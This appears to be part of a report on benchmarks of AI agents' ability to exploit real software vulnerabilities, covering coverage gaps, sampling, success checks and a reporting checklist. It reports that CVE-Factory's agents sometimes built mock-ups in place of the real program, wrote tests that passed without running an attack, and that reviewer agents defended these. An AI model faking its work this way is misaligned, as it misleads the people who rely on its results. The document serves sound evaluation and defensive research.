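### Real-CVE scores in system cards

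OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber risk, and the UK AI Security Institute says its own network result supports this rating. OpenAI has also published GPT-6 Astra results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. These suites can reasonably support a decision to treat a model as dangerous even though they leave out most commercial products, because strong results on browsers and widely used programs are serious enough on their own.

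OpenAI discloses some limits, such as that familiar old vulnerabilities may have affected its ExploitBench score. Such warnings help a reader judge *r*, the success rate on covered software, but not *u*, the share of software without tasks. Results split by type of target, as in Sandbox Bench, are more useful for judging coverage than ExploitGym's single percentage.

Anthropic's wording can suggest that its evaluations cover more than they do. For example, it makes a claim about the "overall" cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Readers who don't know the test suites can't tell from such wording which kinds of software are missing. This matters little when a company concludes that a model needs strong safeguards, but it would matter a great deal if the company used a low score to justify weaker ones.

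### Why high and low scores support different conclusions

A high score can show that an agent is dangerous because, as Charrier and colleagues note, one point of failure is enough for a breach. Suppose a company has ten unpatched flaws, drawn at random from CISA's April-to-June list, and the agent's overall success rate is 8.4%, the lower limit in the earlier example. If the attempts are independent, the agent has a 58% chance of exploiting at least one flaw (1 − 0.916¹⁰).

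An attacker can also choose targets that suit the agent. An agent that can exploit most critical flaws in WordPress plugins is a danger to websites with unpatched plugins, regardless of how well it can attack phones. Attackers already use many such flaws, as VulnCheck's list shows. The list also has AI products newly exploited in 2026, including LoLLMs, which supplies three of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks.

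A score is good evidence of danger only if the benchmark is sound. The success check has to detect real attacks, and the tasks should resemble software that people use. An agent that repeats a memorized, published attack can still harm anyone who hasn't installed the update, and CISA's 2026 additions to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities include flaws from as early as 2008. But the attack was already available to people without the agent, so the agent may add less danger than its score suggests.

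A low score rules out much less. Even if an agent fails every task, its overall success rate could still be as high as *u*, which is 91% in the example with CISA's list. Without an assumption about the untested software, a suite has to cover more than 90% of a target population to show that an agent would succeed on less than 10% of it.

An agent can also score badly on software that it could attack under other conditions. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. But Opus 4.7 averaged only 14 minutes and 54 model calls per task, compared with 67 minutes and 286 calls for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours, so Opus 4.7 may have scored lower mainly because it stopped early.

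KEX-bench's limit on tool calls may have led its scores to understate what the agents can do. Among failed Windows runs with a reference proof of concept, about 16% had used at least 90% of their permitted calls. Jang and colleagues say a higher limit might have helped such runs. An attacker who can pay for more attempts, or who writes better instructions for the agent, wouldn't face the same limit.

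## How to build and report a broader suite

A suite supports only weak claims about software types it leaves out, however many tasks it has. AI agents have made it much cheaper to rebuild known vulnerabilities, but most of the ones they have rebuilt so far are in web applications and libraries. Builders who want to cover other software types have to plan for them from the start.

### Choosing the population and the sample

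The builder should name the target population before looking for tasks. This population might be every vulnerability that CISA added to its catalogue over a stated period, or every known flaw in the software a hospital runs. If it isn't named first, it tends to become whatever the team managed to build.

The next step is to divide the population by software type and draw a random sample within each. A single sample from the whole population would leave some types with very few tasks. Browsers make up 5% of CISA's additions from April to June 2026, so a 100-task suite in those proportions would have about five browser tasks. With 30 tasks per type and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 18 percentage points either way, which is wide but narrow enough to tell a 20% success rate from a 60% one.

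CISA's additions, excluding tampered releases, fall into six types, which would need 180 tasks. Weighting each type's success rate by its share of the population gives an average with an interval of about 9 points either way. At CVE-Bench's 5 to 24 person-hours per task, building them would take 900 to 4,320 person-hours, and tasks on commercial servers would probably take longer than those on web applications. The builder would also need more than three months of additions, because those three months included only four browser flaws.

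Working through the candidates in random order keeps the sample from being skewed towards easy CVEs if the money runs out. Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026) did this in *NICE*, which tested whether AI agents could rebuild vulnerabilities in virtual machines. They drew 110 CVEs at random from a pool of 442 before their budget ran out.

### Logging exclusions

For every candidate that does not become a task, the builder should record its software type, the stage at which it dropped out and the reason. The reason determines the remedy. Money can buy a missing licence and an engineer's time can fix a failed build, but neither helps much if the public record contains almost no detail about the flaw. The builder should also count candidates that nobody tried to build separately from those that failed.

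Published selection logs often leave out the early filtering. He et al. chose ReproBench's 30 firmware CVEs from 696, using rules about available firmware, public information and type of flaw. They don't report how many CVEs each rule removed, so readers can't tell whether missing firmware or missing public information ruled out more of them.

### Checking effects instead of crashes

A suite that relies on crashes to detect success will miss most flaws in permissions, logins and business rules. Nguyen and colleagues' software offers ten reusable success checks, only one of which looks for a crash. Others test whether a user has gained administrator rights, whether a file contains certain text, or whether certain words appear on screen.

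One example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. Three virtual machines act as the server, an ordinary visitor and the attacker. The visitor sends the server a secret number, and the test checks whether that number appears in the data the attacker obtains. The server keeps running during the attack, so a test that only detected crashes would miss it.

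Nguyen and colleagues argue that a fixed set of checks makes it harder for an AI agent to write a test that its own attack is bound to pass. A benchmark should also change the secret on every run, as KEX-bench does, and confirm that the reference attack fails on the patched software.

Testers can demonstrate some effects only by comparison. To demonstrate a login bypass, a tester has to compare what the device does with and without a valid login, as He and colleagues point out.

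### CVE-GENIE

Automated reproduction is the main way to build a broader suite because manual work is so slow. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents that starts from a CVE record, rebuilds the vulnerable program, and writes an attack and a check that the attack succeeded. Other agents review the work at each stage. The system reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

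The checks can cover flaws that never cause a crash. In lunary, a platform for monitoring AI applications, anyone could delete a dataset without logging in. CVE-GENIE's check adds a dataset to the real database, runs the attack and then tests whether the dataset is gone.

The 841 CVEs date from June 2024 to May 2025. Each record had to link to source code on GitHub or name affected versions whose source was public, which excluded closed-source products. CVE-GENIE attempted the CVEs up to three times, with limits of $5 and 45 minutes.

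| Software type | CVEs tried | Reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 383 | 171 | 45% |
| Libraries and frameworks | 224 | 163 | 73% |
| AI platforms | 38 | 22 | 58% |
| Command-line tools | 37 | 18 | 49% |
| Desktop applications | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| Cloud tools | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| Operating systems and runtimes | 31 | 15 | 48% |
| Embedded and networking software | 27 | 11 | 41% |
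| Security tools, blockchain and mobile | 32 | 9 | 28% |

The published counts add up to 839, two short of the 841 total. Web applications and libraries made up 72% of the CVEs that CVE-GENIE tried and 78% of those it reproduced, so automation made the mix slightly narrower. The "operating systems" row is less promising than it looks, because the pool that Nguyen and colleagues drew from the same 841 CVEs contained no kernel or system vulnerabilities.

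The 428 reproduced CVEs cover 22 of the set's 29 programming languages and 141 of its 186 CWE types. Ullah and colleagues don't give success rates by language, but they list the 16 projects with the most reproduced CVEs, which account for 118 of the 428. Of those 118, 46 come from projects written mainly in TypeScript and 32 from PHP projects. Lunary alone accounts for 35.

Success rates also varied by weakness type.

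| Weakness | Reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns that take extremely long to match | 15 of 19 | 79% |
| Heap buffer overflow | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| SQL injection | 11 of 21 | 52% |
| Cross-site scripting | 65 of 142 | 46% |
| Server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server send requests | 7 of 22 | 32% |
| Use of freed memory | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Across the 25 most common weakness types, CVE-GENIE reproduced 56% of the flaws with a public proof of concept and 43% of those without one. A suite built this way will therefore lean towards well-documented flaws.

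Many failures had little to do with how hard the flaw was to attack. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on a similar system, lists 198 CVEs that reached a time or cost limit, 110 that failed during set-up and 52 that hit other errors. The agents couldn't build the discussion software Discourse for any of its CVEs, because its main help file only linked to instructions on a website they couldn't open. They could use only the command line, which may help explain their poor result on desktop applications.

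### CVE-Factory and LiveCVEBench

CVE-Factory, by Luo and colleagues, turns CVE records into repair tasks. To select CVEs, it first scored each one on how easy it looked to reproduce. A public exploit earned 30 points and a link to a patch earned 15. Python and Node.js software earned 20, while C and C++ earned only 2 to 5. Firmware lost 50 points and operating systems lost 30. A Python flaw with a public exploit and a linked patch would therefore score 65, a similar flaw in C about 50, and one in router firmware −5.

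The selection then gave extra points for new weakness types and new repositories, and allowed at most ten CVEs from any one repository or weakness category. It had no bonus or cap for software type. Finally, an AI model removed near-duplicates and CVEs that would not run in Linux containers, leaving 554 candidates across 15 languages and 123 weakness types. Luo and colleagues don't report the number removed, but there were 7,152 new records in December 2025 alone.

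| Stage | CVEs | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 554 | 100% |
| Reported by CVE-Factory as successes | 499 | 90.1% |
| Passed manual review | 312 | 56.3% |

Reviewers rejected 187 of the reported successes. In 94 cases, the agents had built a mock-up instead of using the real program. In another 51, the tests searched the source code for suspicious text without running an attack, and 24 revealed the repair. The other 18 had faults such as invalid tests or repairs.

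The paper's headline success rate is 66.2%, which does not match 312 out of 554. Luo and colleagues say they excluded CVEs that were objectively impossible to reproduce, but removing the 42 whose software was unavailable raises the rate only to 60.9%. They don't state the denominator. The figure does fit 312 out of 471, which is what remains after also removing 35 failures caused by the team's own test-reading script and 6 caused by outside problems such as network timeouts. If that is how they calculated it, 66.2% describes how the agents did when nothing else went wrong. A builder planning a suite should use 56.3%. (The paper's introduction gives 454 candidates, probably a misprint, since the 499 successes and 55 failures add up to 554.)

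Success rates by language ranged from 46.1% for shell scripts to 65.3% for JavaScript. Tasks with two containers succeeded most often, so the pipeline also favours the standard pairing of a web application and a database.

Luo and colleagues built LiveCVEBench from verified reproductions and plan to keep updating it. It has 190 tasks from 153 repositories. In each task, the agent gets a complaint written as if by an ordinary user and must find and repair the flaw. Automatic tests check that the attack no longer works and that the program still works properly. The tasks cover 14 languages and 74 weakness types, and 53 tasks use more than one container. PHP appears in 76 tasks, JavaScript in 53 and Python in 48, with some tasks counted under several languages.

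LiveCVEBench covers far more programming languages than CVE-Bench, but it measures how well agents repair vulnerabilities. To use its tasks to test how well agents attack, a builder would have to replace the built-in attack with a check that detects any successful attack by the agent.

### When AI agents build the tasks

A suite built by AI agents will contain only vulnerabilities that AI agents can reproduce, so scores on it will partly reflect that selection.

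Suppose a population has 100 vulnerabilities and the building agents can reproduce 50 of them. The agent under test can exploit 40 of those 50, but only 5 of the other 50. It scores 80% on the finished suite, although its success rate on the whole population is 45%. Reweighting by software type can't correct this, because the vulnerabilities that the building agents reproduce are also the easier ones within each type.

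A builder can estimate the bias by having people build a random sample of the failures. If they build 10 of the 50 and the agent exploits 1, the estimate for the whole population is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. Ten tasks are too few for a precise figure, and people will fail to build some as well. But at CVE-Bench's rates, building ten tasks would take only 50 to 240 hours.

Keeping only the flaws that agents can reproduce can also change the mix of software. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested reproduced 82.9% of the JavaScript flaws in SecBench.js but only 54.3% of the flaws in PatchEval. A builder who started with equal numbers from each would end up with about 60% of the tasks coming from SecBench.js.

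Models related to the agents that build a benchmark might also have an advantage on it. CVE-Factory's agents run on Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.5 got the highest score on LiveCVEBench, at 42.3%. But this is weak evidence of bias, because in the same paper Opus 4.5 also got the highest score on PatchEval, which human experts built.

Comparisons with expert work can't rule out the problem either. When CVE-Factory rebuilt 215 PatchEval tasks, its repairs passed the experts' tests 95% of the time. This is good evidence that its finished tasks are sound, but people had already shown that all 215 could be rebuilt.

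### Mock-ups that pass for real software

Mock-ups are a more serious fault, because a task can appear to work without containing the vulnerable program. Luo and colleagues found that the decision to use a mock-up often came early, when an agent collecting information concluded that the real program was too complicated. Later agents accepted this, and even the agent responsible for the final check sometimes defended the mock-up.

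Independent review helps when AI agents reproduce CVEs. On 15 CVEs that the complete CVE-GENIE system could reproduce, a version without the agents that review its work genuinely reproduced only 8. Luo and colleagues' first AI reviewer wrongly accepted 16 of 70 cases, mostly because it relied on earlier agents' explanations. They then gave it a list of ten kinds of fault and instructed it to ignore those explanations, after which its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 500 CVEs. A stricter test would exclude any cases used to write the new instructions.

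The builder can also require proof of where the software came from. ReproBench's scorer, for example, checks for the downloaded firmware, the unpacked program and the logs. The builder could publish the download address and checksum of every vulnerable program, so outsiders could confirm that a task contains the real one.

### Why many weakness types don't ensure many software types

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) was designed to cover as many weakness types as possible. Its 250 repair tasks cover 185 CWE types in eight languages. The team inserted new flaws into open-source projects instead of using real CVEs, so they could choose which weaknesses to include without waiting for suitable CVEs.

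They also found that CWE-bench covers 183 of the 956 active entries in the CWE catalogue, or 19%. It includes 185 entries in total, but the catalogue has since retired two of them. Coverage across their ten classes ranges from 16% of access-control weaknesses to 50% of injection weaknesses. Another 262 entries fall outside those classes, including 102 about hardware design and 115 about code quality.

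These percentages are shares of weakness types, not of vulnerabilities. Cross-site scripting is a single entry in the catalogue, but it accounted for 18.7% of the CVE records in MITRE's latest ranking. A suite that covers 19% of the catalogue could therefore represent a much larger or smaller share of real flaws.

The paper's comparison with seven other repair benchmarks lists their weakness types, languages and sources of flaws, but not their software types. Weakness type and software type are largely independent. Missing authorization, for example, can occur in a WordPress plugin, a phone app or a router's settings page. A team could therefore cover most of the catalogue of weaknesses using only web applications and libraries.

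| Collection | Range of weaknesses | Most common software |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE's reproductions | 141 CWE types | Web applications and libraries, 78% |
| LiveCVEBench | 74 CWE types | Web software, 63% |
| NICE archive | All ten top-level CWE groups | Applications without a graphical interface, 88% |

The NICE archive has 56 vulnerabilities. Only three are in kernels and only one is in a graphical application, even though the archive's virtual machines can run both.

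CWE-bench gives a good reason to publish results by category. Its four best agents score between 64.2% and 67.1% overall, but the leader changes with the kind of weakness. For example, GPT-6 Astra leads on cryptography and secrets with 79.5%, while Claude Opus 5.5 leads on C and C++ code with 75.0%. Each weakness class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so some changes in rank may be due to chance. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend reporting every class separately. The same argument applies to software types, where ExploitGym and KEX-bench often showed larger differences.

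### Other remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it adds | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found by audit | Flaws that fuzzers miss | Someone has to write and check the triggering inputs |
| Withholding source code | Practice on compiled programs | Models may remember public code |
| Virtual machines | Kernels and attacks across several computers | More memory, storage and set-up work |
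| Licensed software | Commercial products | Licences, and limits on sharing copies |
| Private test sets | Protection against memorized answers | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks |

ExploitGym shows the value and limits of adding bugs from audits. Wang and colleagues searched a public database for flaws in fuzzed projects and removed any whose record mentioned fuzzing. An AI agent wrote the missing inputs needed to trigger the flaws, and people checked them. This added bugs found in a different way, but no new software types, because all the bugs came from projects that OSS-Fuzz already tested. It also brought back some of the circularity, because flaws the AI agent couldn't trigger were left out.

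Virtual machines are becoming easier to share. A NICE task is a short text file from which a computer can rebuild the machines, which avoids distributing huge disk images. In the test of automated reproduction, agents succeeded on 60 of the 110 CVEs at an average cost of $0.73 per CVE, and people confirmed all 12 of the successes they reviewed. Each machine had 8 GB of memory and 80 GB of disk space. But NICE runs only Linux and relies on a public proof of concept.

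Adding licensed software would probably improve coverage most. Covering commercial server software and network equipment would cut the untested share of CISA's April-to-June list by up to 59 percentage points. The builder can publish set-up scripts and let users supply their own copies of the software, as the KEX-bench team did for Windows, though fewer people will be able to repeat the test.

CWE-bench has 100 public tasks and 150 private ones. The two sets ranked the 11 agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.82, and an agent's scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average. However, Gemini 4 Argon led on the public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first on the private ones. Outsiders can check the public tasks for errors, but they have to take the quality of the private ones on trust.

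### A reporting checklist

Anyone publishing a score from a real-CVE suite should include:

- the target population, its source and its dates
- the version of the task list, with the number of vulnerabilities and projects
- labels for language, weakness, software type and how each bug was found
- the number of candidates excluded at each stage, with reasons, by software type
- who built the tasks, which AI models helped, and how many tasks failed manual review
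- what the agent receives, what it has to achieve and how the success check works
- the number of attempts, the time and cost limits, and which defences were on
- successes and attempts for each software type, with intervals
- any overall average, with the weights used to calculate it
- the share of the population with no tasks, and the lowest and highest overall success rates that this allows
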